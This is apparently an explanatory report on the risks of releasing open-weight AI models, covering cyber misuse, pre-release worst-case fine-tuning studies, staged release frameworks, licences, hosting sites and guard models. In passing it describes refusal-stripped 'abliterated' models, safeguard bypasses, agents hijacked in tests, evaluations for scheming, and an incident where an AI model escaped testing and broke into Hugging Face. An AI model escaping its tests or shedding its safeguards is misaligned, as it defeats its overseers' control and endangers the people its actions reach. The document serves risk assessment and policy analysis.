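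None of these numbers is very exact. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days in early November to 93 by 3 December. *How far behind are open models?* also describes a "winner's-curse" bias. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run, and if testers run more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to get lucky first, which makes the lag look longer. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer than the measured one.

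### The lag as preparation time

While only closed models have a given ability, providers can offer it to defenders and try to block attackers. AISI therefore sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix flaws before anyone can search for them with an unfiltered model. Security researchers quoted in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) similarly say that companies using closed models may still have an edge over attackers using open ones.

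Defenders can't use all of this time for finding flaws:

time left to search = lag − wait for access − time to repair and install

If open models lag closed ones by five months, and defenders wait one month for access and need three months to write, test and install repairs, they have one month to search for flaws. With a four-month lag, they would have none. These figures are illustrative, but Anthropic reported that its Glasswing partners took longer to repair flaws than to find them. The head start also helps less if attackers can get past the closed model's filters in the meantime.

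Published security fixes can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this at Epoch AI with Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the update reaches users. Using security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to visit a web page for an attacker to copy files from their computer.

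This is better evidence of added risk than anything Kapoor and colleagues had in 2024. But it was a controlled test, and criminals would still have to get people to visit the page. A closed provider might not have stopped the work either, since a security team checking its own browser could send nearly the same request.

### Documented misuse

Cases in which someone has publicly tied a cyberattack to a particular model mostly involve closed ones. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) opens with three incidents. One is the espionage campaign that Anthropic found on its own service in 2025, which the attackers ran almost entirely with AI. Another is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which was an escape from testing rather than misuse by a customer. In the third, suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations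 in an Asian country in August 2026, and Booz Allen doesn't name the model. (Booz Allen is a US government contractor that argues for more spending on AI attack and defence, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious.)

The record on fraud is less specific. Sanabria cites evidence that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages and clone websites, but an email doesn't show whether an open or a closed model wrote it.

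Sexual imagery is the clearest case of open models increasing harm. People had long used Photoshop to fake sexual pictures of others without consent, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image generators made the problem worse because someone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and then share it with people who had no technical skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents and judge the marginal risk to be considerable. Many of these generators run on a laptop or phone, so withdrawing them isn't feasible. Acting against the fine-tuned versions and the websites that spread the pictures is more practical. For imagery of children, another concern is that the volume of generated material could overwhelm the police.

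These programs produce pictures, whereas Inkling and most of the models compared here produce text, so the finding doesn't carry over directly. It still illustrates high marginal risk under the framework, because the new tools don't require the skill that older ones did and the existing defences were weak. For cyberattacks, by contrast, criminals already had effective tools and defenders have more ways to respond.

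### Why abuse of downloaded models is harder to see

It would be a mistake to conclude from the named cyberattacks that closed models are misused more. The number of known cases depends on detection as well as on misuse:

known cases = actual cases × share that someone detects, traces to a model and makes public

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with closed services and another 1,000 with downloaded models. If providers find and publish 5% of the first group, the public learns of 50 cases. If investigators identify the model in 0.5% of the second group, the public learns of 5. Closed models would then appear to be misused ten times as often, although misuse was equal. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

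A closed provider keeps records of its users' requests, but a model run on private machines leaves no central record, so investigators have to rely on traces on the victim's network or a seized computer. Many people, however, run open models through hosting companies. Kapoor and colleagues note that these companies know which models their customers use, so developers could arrange some monitoring with them. A cloud provider that only rents out processors wouldn't normally know which models its customers run.

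Closed providers' reports also have biases. A provider can publish only what it detects, chooses what to publish, and has an interest in showing that its monitoring works.

Total harm is easier to observe than to trace to a particular model. If an open model made attacks much more common or damaging, hospitals and companies would notice even if nobody could identify the model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) uses this kind of evidence. Lambert had argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month, was about as capable as Mythos Preview, and that little seemed to have changed. On this view, a leak of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing the disaster some people predicted.

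A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, along with more reported hacks. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert, who has helped build open models and admits to not being a cyber expert, largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Disclosures rise when defenders find more flaws, so they don't measure the number of attacks, and Lambert doesn't establish how many of them involved open models. A few weeks without a catastrophe is decent evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it can't rule out a slower increase in ordinary crime.

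### Defenders can download the models too

Open models also reduce some risks by helping people find flaws in software. Z.ai said in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. However, Z.ai was promoting its own product, and the flaws still have to be fixed after they are found.

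More importantly, Z.ai found these flaws before it published the weights, so finding them wasn't a benefit of openness. A developer could do the same with a model it never released, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Work counts as a benefit of release only if defenders couldn't have done it, or would have done it less well, with a closed model.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in at the company because closed models' guardrails interfered with its work. A hospital supplier can use an open model to search its private code for flaws without sending that code to another company. The low prices in AISI's tests help a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software as much as they help a criminal. eWeek reports that independent tests by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found GLM-5.2 competitive at certain kinds of flaw detection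 and investigation. Even Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor and criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that its abilities can help defenders.

Defenders have an advantage whichever model they use, because they can see their own source code, logs and network traffic, while an attacker usually has to work from outside. Kapoor and colleagues relied on this advantage when they judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low, but they also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't drastically shift the balance between attack and defence.

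The lag supports the assumption about access, at least for organisations that closed providers approve. The assumption about investment looks weaker. Emergency responders were already strained in October, and the Firefox test worked because existing fixes hadn't yet reached users. Even if someone with a closed model finds and fixes a flaw well before any open model can exploit it, a hospital that takes months to install updates could remain exposed.

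## How do developers decide whether to release weights?

A developer can't withdraw published weights, so it has to judge before release what a capable attacker could make from them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates are weak evidence of how a retrained copy would behave.

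The alternative is worst-case testing. The developer fine-tunes a private copy of its own model for dangerous use, as an attacker would, then measures what the copy can do and compares the result with what people can already get elsewhere. If even this copy adds little, it matters less that people will be able to remove the model's refusals after release.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the approach. Wallace's team at OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker with specialist data and perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They tested the larger gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity. They did not test whether it could improve itself, a risk OpenAI also tracks, because they judged gpt-oss too far from a dangerous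 level.

The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it further to make it more capable in each domain.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions for the release decision. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune the model to a level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

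For comparison, the team used three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, often by little |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web browsing |
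| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. The exception was a set of troubleshooting questions based on unpublished laboratory protocols, where gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models even before the extra training.

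Cyber training on 264 puzzles barely improved the model's scores, and there were no refusals to remove because the unmodified model never refused the hacking tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

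OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. The company published the weights, and the team says its findings contributed to that decision.

The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But in biology they compared it with a version of o3 that had no refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3. For anyone who can't jailbreak o3, gpt-oss adds more capability than the table suggests. OpenAI built the model, chose the tests and decided to release it, but the public weights allow others to repeat the work if they can pay for it.

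A worst-case test only covers the training methods that testers try. Further training barely changed gpt-oss's cyber scores in the tests by Wallace's team. But according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* card, it more than doubled the ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a pretrained base. Z.ai has a developer's resources and isn't the kind of attacker Wallace's team had in mind. Still, the company writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", so a tester assessing GLM-5.2 a few months earlier would have had to predict an improvement that its own developer underestimated.

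### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Inkling was not among the most capable models when it came out in July 2026, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether releasing its weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company also considered whether the model's ability to accept images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make a harmful ability easier to use.

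The company ran three sets of internal tests. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and measured what the model knew and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the model as an agent. The third was the multimodal test with harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. The company says Inkling's results in all three were similar to those of other open-weight models.

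Four outside organisations tested the model before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in the weapons and cyber domains.
- Apollo Research tested for loss of control, such as scheming, sabotage and the model's awareness that someone was testing it.

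According to the summary of their work, the testers either found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models or, "where relevant", found Inkling's safeguards no weaker than those of the existing models. The second finding is much less reassuring when the other models have poor safeguards.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned "helpful-only" variants, which comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them. These gave no new help with weapons or cyber tasks and stayed comparable to existing open models. OpenAI ran a similar test in the first half of its study, then trained its model to get better at the dangerous tasks themselves. Thinking Machines doesn't report doing this second step, so its result is weaker evidence about what an attacker with a large budget could do.

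The company concluded that release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what existing open models posed. It published no scores for any of this work, including the helpful-only variants, and didn't name the models it used for comparison or say how large a difference it would have considered material. The conclusion may well be right, because stronger open models were available, but readers can't check how close the decision was. In Reflection's later agent tests, Inkling was hijacked more often than any of the other ten open models, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have called such a result "in line".

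Thinking Machines describes a more gradual path for stronger models. A developer would start with API access for a few users, widen it under monitoring, offer hosted fine-tuning, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. The company says it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process, though it plans to publish stop conditions later.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

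Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving access to vetted security partners and then to API users before it published the weights, two weeks after the announcement. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. (Concordia AI later wrote its release framework with Z.ai.)

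The delay gave defenders a small head start. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model if maintainers wanted it. But two weeks is a short time to repair software, and even Anthropic's Glasswing partners, who had months, fell behind on repairs.

Two weeks might be long enough to find out whether a model's safeguards work, but testing helps only if a bad result can change the release plan, and Z.ai had given the approximate release date at the start. The GLM-5.3 card lists scores on 16 benchmarks, including three for cyber ability, but no safety test results. Within about two months, Anthropic had bypassed the safeguards in most of its simulated tests, and Irregular had found no refusals in its attack scenarios. Either the partners missed these weaknesses in August, in which case the testing was inadequate, or they found them and Z.ai released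 the weights anyway.

The staged release was still better than publishing the weights on the first day. Z.ai told the public about the danger before anyone could download the weights, and it had a chance to withhold them.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 the two organisations published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which would make staged release a regular option. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions.

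The deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what oversight. A closed provider knows roughly what this will be, but a downloaded model might be run in a hospital, a bank or a private flat.

The threat source is who or what could cause the harm. For misuse, this ranges from ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks, through skilled programmers and professional teams, to groups with resources similar to those of the model's developer. Publishing the weights gives all of them access to the model, and skilled users can share modified versions with the others.

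Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the most capability a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, so the assessment has to include worst-case testing.

Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, through such things as prompt software updates or checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Open models can improve it by giving defenders better tools. The four dimensions combine into one condition:

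a release is unacceptable if exposure (from environment, threat source and capability) > what resilience can absorb

The condition is meant to be applied through "holistic judgment" rather than calculation, since its dimensions have no units. It explains why the same model could be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next, after hospitals have improved their defences. It also implies a stricter limit for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because a closed provider can reduce some of the risk with its own controls.

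The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions with their safeguards removed | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage access, for example through vetted users or an API |
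| Red | The model crosses a defined limit, such as one for cyber offence or biological threats | Suspend the release and re-evaluate |

If a model turns out to be red after release, the developer can't do much. Tse and colleagues say the response must then shift to hosting platforms, deployers and defenders.

### Which zone would GLM-5.3 be in?

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of their approach. They write that Z.ai published the weights only after safety evaluations were complete. Their source is Z.ai's statement of 14 August, two weeks before the release, so it can only have described a plan. Their account of the release doesn't mention the tests that outsiders ran in September and October.

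Those tests make green hard to defend. The environment was unrestricted, and GLM-5.3 was open to every kind of attacker. CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute both rated its capability as high. Green also requires that versions without safeguards pose an acceptable risk, and GLM-5.3 had almost no safeguards when it was released. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, conclude that its lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

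Yellow fits better, and Z.ai treated the model that way for two weeks. But the vetting and monitoring that made the risk tolerable don't apply to downloaded copies. To move from yellow to full release, Z.ai needed evidence that the remaining risk had become broadly acceptable without vetting or monitoring. It might have argued that defenders had used the head start well, or that real networks are much harder to attack than simulated ones, but it hasn't published either argument.

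Whether GLM-5.3 was red depends on the limit for cyber offence in a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The public results don't clearly show that it was red. Irregular's results, for example, were serious but didn't show that GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks reliably. It seems that the framework would have supported a longer yellow stage but would not have forced Z.ai to accept one, because the developer classifies the model.

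### The shifting baseline

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is the right way to evaluate openness. The approach makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model that adds no risk only deprives honest users of its benefits.

The trouble comes when developers apply the test repeatedly. Suppose they may release any model that exceeds the best existing open one by no more than 2 points on some scale of risk. Each release becomes the baseline for the next, so the total can rise like this:

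level after n releases = starting level + (2 × n)

After ten releases the level is 20 points higher, although every developer passed the test honestly and nobody decided that a 20-point rise was acceptable. Wallace's team warned in the gpt-oss study that small increases can compound in this way, and Tse and colleagues make the same point.

Measurement error makes this problem worse. Some tests in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several points wide, so a real increase of 2 points could easily look like no increase. A series of such increases could raise the level by 20 points without any developer detecting a rise.

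Real increases have been larger and less even. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open model as of June 2026. It scored 24.4 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's figures. Kimi K3 raised that to 32.2, close to the 32% that CAISI measured independently, and GLM-5.3 reached 54.4 in August. The score rose by 30 points in about two months, and 22 of those points came from GLM-5.3.

An average score can also hide gains at the top of the scale. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks in a joint US and UK test. GLM-5.3 achieved it on eight in a later Japanese test. The testers used different settings, so the comparison is loose, but going from none to eight probably matters more to a hospital than an equal gain in points lower down the scale.

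GLM-5.3 also shows how much a marginal-risk test depends on the baseline. It was a large advance over the best open model and should have failed a strict test against that baseline. It added nothing new compared with Anthropic's closed Fable 5, which scored 78.0, but only if one ignores the safeguards that kept most attackers from using Fable 5 that way. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, any other developer could release a model scoring 54 and truthfully report no added risk over existing open models.

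If developers judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available, the least cautious developer sets the baseline for everyone. A company that holds back a dangerous model can release it once a rival publishes something similar. Thinking Machines says that a model held back today can become less risky as the ecosystem changes. That is true if defences have improved. If the only change is that another developer has released a similar model, the second release may add little risk, but the world is no safer than when the company decided to wait.

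### Absolute thresholds and proportional evaluation

The most direct remedy is an absolute threshold, a level of capability above which nobody publishes weights, regardless of what is already available. If the scale above starts at 30 and the threshold is 40, the fifth release reaches the limit and the sixth isn't published. OpenAI's High level served partly as such a threshold for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. They also expect that even small open models may eventually reach High.

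Once one developer releases a model that exceeds an absolute threshold, the others must still withhold models that would add almost no risk, while users download the one already released. A marginal test avoids this problem. An absolute threshold therefore matters most for the developer about to raise the baseline, and it does little if that developer hasn't agreed to it. This is one reason people want shared standards instead of company policies. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release, along with stronger safeguards and more resilient societies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk, so that a model too dangerous to publish could still reach some users.

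Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. A simple way for a developer to do this would be to compare its model with both today's best open model and the best from a year ago, and explain both differences. This wouldn't stop the level from rising, but the developer would have to notice and defend the rise.

Developers also have to decide how much testing each model needs. A study on the scale of OpenAI's would be wasteful for a small model that is far from having any dangerous ability. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluations were mostly designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked whether 37 families of open models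 released between January 2025 and April 2026 followed them. Only one family met all four of the practices labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

In Tse and colleagues' version of proportionality, open models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. Those level with the best closed models would go through standard evaluations, and those well below them would need only light checks. But as closed models improve, an open model can fall into the lightest category while being more dangerous than anything available a year earlier. The category also depends on the test. In Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 beat every closed model on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, but trailed Fable 5 by almost 24 points on ExploitBench. It would be in the top category on the first test and possibly the bottom one on the second. Tying the amount of testing to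 absolute ability would avoid this, as would using whichever result is more worrying.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant evaluations after any material change in training, tools or release method. Under that rule, the developer of GLM-5.3 could not reuse GLM-5.2's results just because the two models share a base.

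## Who is responsible after the weights are released?

A developer can evaluate only the model it publishes. Other people then change that model, and the developer may never see the results.

Suppose a developer publishes a model on Hugging Face. A hobbyist fine-tunes it and uploads the new version. An inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them, offers that version through an API. A start-up builds a phone assistant on the API, and one of its customers uses the assistant to make scam calls. Everyone in this chain sees something different:

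| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Download counts and public reports | Use of its own hosted service, and later releases |
| Modifier | The changes it made and its own test results | Publication of its own version |
| Hosting site | The files, their description and the uploader's account | Further downloads from its pages |
| Inference provider | Its customers' accounts, the model they chose and their traffic | A customer's access |
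| Deployer | Its users' requests and the agent's tool calls | A user, a tool or the whole product |
| User | Their own requests and the answers | Their own use |

Only the inference provider and the start-up are in a position to notice the scam calls while they are happening. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, argues that inference providers should therefore check customers who run models without refusals on a large scale. (Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which tests models for terrorist misuse and wants more such testing.)

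That would help with the start-up's customer. But a criminal who downloads the model and runs it privately is the modifier, deployer and user at once, and has no inference provider. The developer may not even know the criminal's name. Hugging Face lets developers require people to register before downloading a model, but its record for *GLM-5.3* shows that Z.ai did not require this.

### What do the licences require?

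A licence is the main way for a developer to set rules for people who use its model after release, but many developers set almost none. MIT and Apache 2.0, both written for ordinary software, let anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences like these, and another 17.8% have custom licences that include rules on use.

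Meta's Llama licences, the best-known custom licences, include an acceptable-use policy that forbids uses such as creating malware. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has a similar policy. One of its licences also forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", a rule that protects MiniMax's business more than the public.

Other conditions depend on a company's size, what it sells or how the model is used. Mistral's Devstral 2 has what Willison calls a "janky" version of the MIT licence, which gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A 2026 MiniMax licence in ScanCode LicenseDB allows personal use and non-commercial research free of charge. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that businesses that sell inference or fine-tuning need a commercial agreement to use Kimi K3.

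GLM-5.3's licence has an unusual security clause. A company that sells access to models must pass Z.ai's security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if the company and its affiliates took in more than $10 billion over any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers, within reason. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence doesn't define "affiliates".

This clause is an odd safeguard because it applies to a few giant companies, which probably already have security teams, but exempts small hosts that sell access to anyone with a payment card. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller multimodal model that Z.ai released under the plain MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

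Google has moved to less restrictive terms. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier Gemma models, required anyone who passed a model on to include Google's use restrictions in their own agreements. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a switch to Apache 2.0, whose terms developers already understand. Brand and Lambert say Meta has also switched to Apache 2.0, although Muse Spark Open has its own licence. They also say the leading Chinese developers are becoming more restrictive.

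### Can a licence prevent misuse?

A licence's acceptable-use policy can influence companies that want to obey it. A bank's lawyers will read the policy and may block a project because of it. Someone planning to break into a hospital is already prepared to commit a crime, so breaching a licence is unlikely to worry them.

Even a developer that found the culprit might have a weak case. Copyright generally protects what humans create, and training software sets the weights, so courts may decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that there is no settled precedent on this question. Without copyright, a developer would probably have to rely on the licence as a contract, which is harder to enforce against someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

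The disputes that drew attention to model licences in March 2026 were about crediting the original developer. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 without crediting Moonshot AI. Days later, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting DeepSeek's MIT licence file. Public pressure may work on companies like these because they have customers and a reputation to protect. Neither dispute tested whether a developer can use a licence to stop someone from causing harm, and it would be a mistake to rely on licences for that.

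Custom licences also burden honest users. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar and unclear terms create legal risks that real open-source licences don't. Google's switch to Apache 2.0 removed that burden and probably gave up little real protection.

### How use restrictions disappear

Even an honest company won't know to follow a licence restriction it never sees. A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's abilities, but the original licence doesn't automatically appear on the new model's page. Whoever fine-tuned the model has to state it again there.

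Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. The derived models included fine-tuned and compressed versions, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. The researchers then used a program to search the licence texts for restrictions on harmful use. In a test on 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model, 96% of the licences the program flagged had such restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them.

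The team began with 1,916 original models that had such restrictions, then followed 133,812 descendants up to 10 steps away. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If the curve starts at 100%, this gives:

share still showing a restriction after *h* steps ≈ 0.5^(h / 1.31)

The chance that a model's page mentions any restriction on use is about 59% after one step of modification, 20% after three and 7% after five. A compressed copy of a merged version of a fine-tuned Llama is three steps from the original, so a hospital that downloads one has roughly a 20% chance of finding any restriction mentioned on the model's page.

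Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public records which rules applied to a model. An outsider could do so for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share was higher at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. The team calls step seven the "governance horizon" because it is the first step at which outsiders can determine the rules for no more than 20% of models.

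The seven-step figure overstates how distant the problem is. If the cut-off were 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would be at step one. Most derived models are only a few steps from an original, so the 38% figure matters more in practice.

Xu and colleagues studied only what was visible on one site at one time, so a missing restriction doesn't show that anyone has broken it or that the legal obligation has ended. They also compared the models with Python software packages, where the share of restrictive licences fell over the first two steps and then levelled off. Packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form, which probably helps. The comparison is loose, though, because the software licences restrict how people share code rather than what they use it for.

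Restrictions are also lost when developers build applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets through models to software on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI-specific licences, some of which ban uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Permissive licences, which impose few conditions, survived all the way from dataset to application 95.1% of the time.

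Hosting sites could fix part of this. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no stated licence inherits its parent's. Applying the rule to half of those models barely changed the horizon, because many had no ancestor with a known licence. A rule that made uploaders declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better, moving the horizon to about step 20 on average when applied to 75% of the unlabelled models. Such a rule would give honest deployers much better information, but it wouldn't make anyone obey the licence.

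### What hosting sites remove

Hugging Face is by far the most important host in these studies. It has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang runs NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the site for about $12.9 billion and promises to keep it open to every model builder. NVIDIA sells the processors that run these models, so it gains when more people download them.

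Hugging Face's rules ban sexual material involving children and anything illegal. The version archived in August 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* also requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that people use a model to make child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts that break the rules. It added the requirement for uploaders after pressure from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which had found Australians using downloaded models to make abuse images of real children. If Hugging Face fails to enforce its new terms, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

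Most models without refusals are still on Hugging Face. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that the site listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, but that figure also includes models with labels such as "uncensored". Both counts rely on how uploaders label their models. They probably include many near-duplicates and miss models whose uploaders didn't disclose that refusals had been removed.

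The labels do reflect how the models behave. Hadley's team tested two publicly available models of this kind, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests related to terrorism. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which drew on 8,608 repositories, tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests. They complied far more often than unmodified models, whose average compliance rate was 19.2%.

Stokel-Walker reports that in November 2026 Hugging Face removed one model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. GitHub also considers marketing when it decides whether an AI project breaks its rules on abuse imagery or extremist propaganda. Marketing is a sensible guide to intent, but an uploader can easily get round this test by describing the same file as a research model.

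Removing every model without refusals would also remove useful ones. Safety testers need them to measure what an attacker could do, and Michigan Public quotes a researcher who says police might use them to simulate terrorist plots. A narrower rule could require users to register before downloading the most capable ones. That would not affect small research models, and the site would have at least some record of who had downloaded the others.

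After a site removes a model, people who have copies can upload it elsewhere. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025, its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved thousands of the models to Hugging Face. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing models' refusals, is already working to keep the program available in case hosting sites take down models altered this way.

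Hosting sites have more control over tools that people use on the site itself. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation. Taking down a tool like this hinders people who can't run a model themselves, probably most of its users.

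### Guard models for deployers

A deployer can replace some of a closed provider's filtering by adding a guard model, and several of these are free to download. Meta's Llama Guard classifies requests and answers by a standard list of hazards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, instead checks text against a policy that the deployer writes. A custom policy suits a hospital, which might want to allow frank questions about overdoses from its doctors but not from anonymous visitors to its website.

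Mistral's Shieldstral also checks text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size. A small guard model costs less to run on every request, which matters for an agent that may read hundreds of documents in one task. But Shieldstral can't screen sound, which a model like Inkling accepts.

The deployer has to decide what the guard checks, what happens when it flags something and who reviews its mistakes. A guard that also checks tool results, for instance, may block a legitimate medical paper.

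A criminal running a private copy of an open model can leave out the guard model, or delete it if the developer included one in the download. Publishing guard models is still worthwhile because most deployers aren't criminals, and many of them couldn't build their own.

### Can anyone trace a model or its output?

Watermarks and fingerprints are meant to help people trace harm to its source. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output, while a fingerprint is a set of characteristics that identifies the model.

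In one common kind of text watermark, the software secretly divides the possible tokens into two halves before each choice and slightly favours one half. A reader won't notice, but someone who knows the secret can count how many tokens come from the favoured halves. Ordinary text should contain about 50%. The strength of the evidence is:

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

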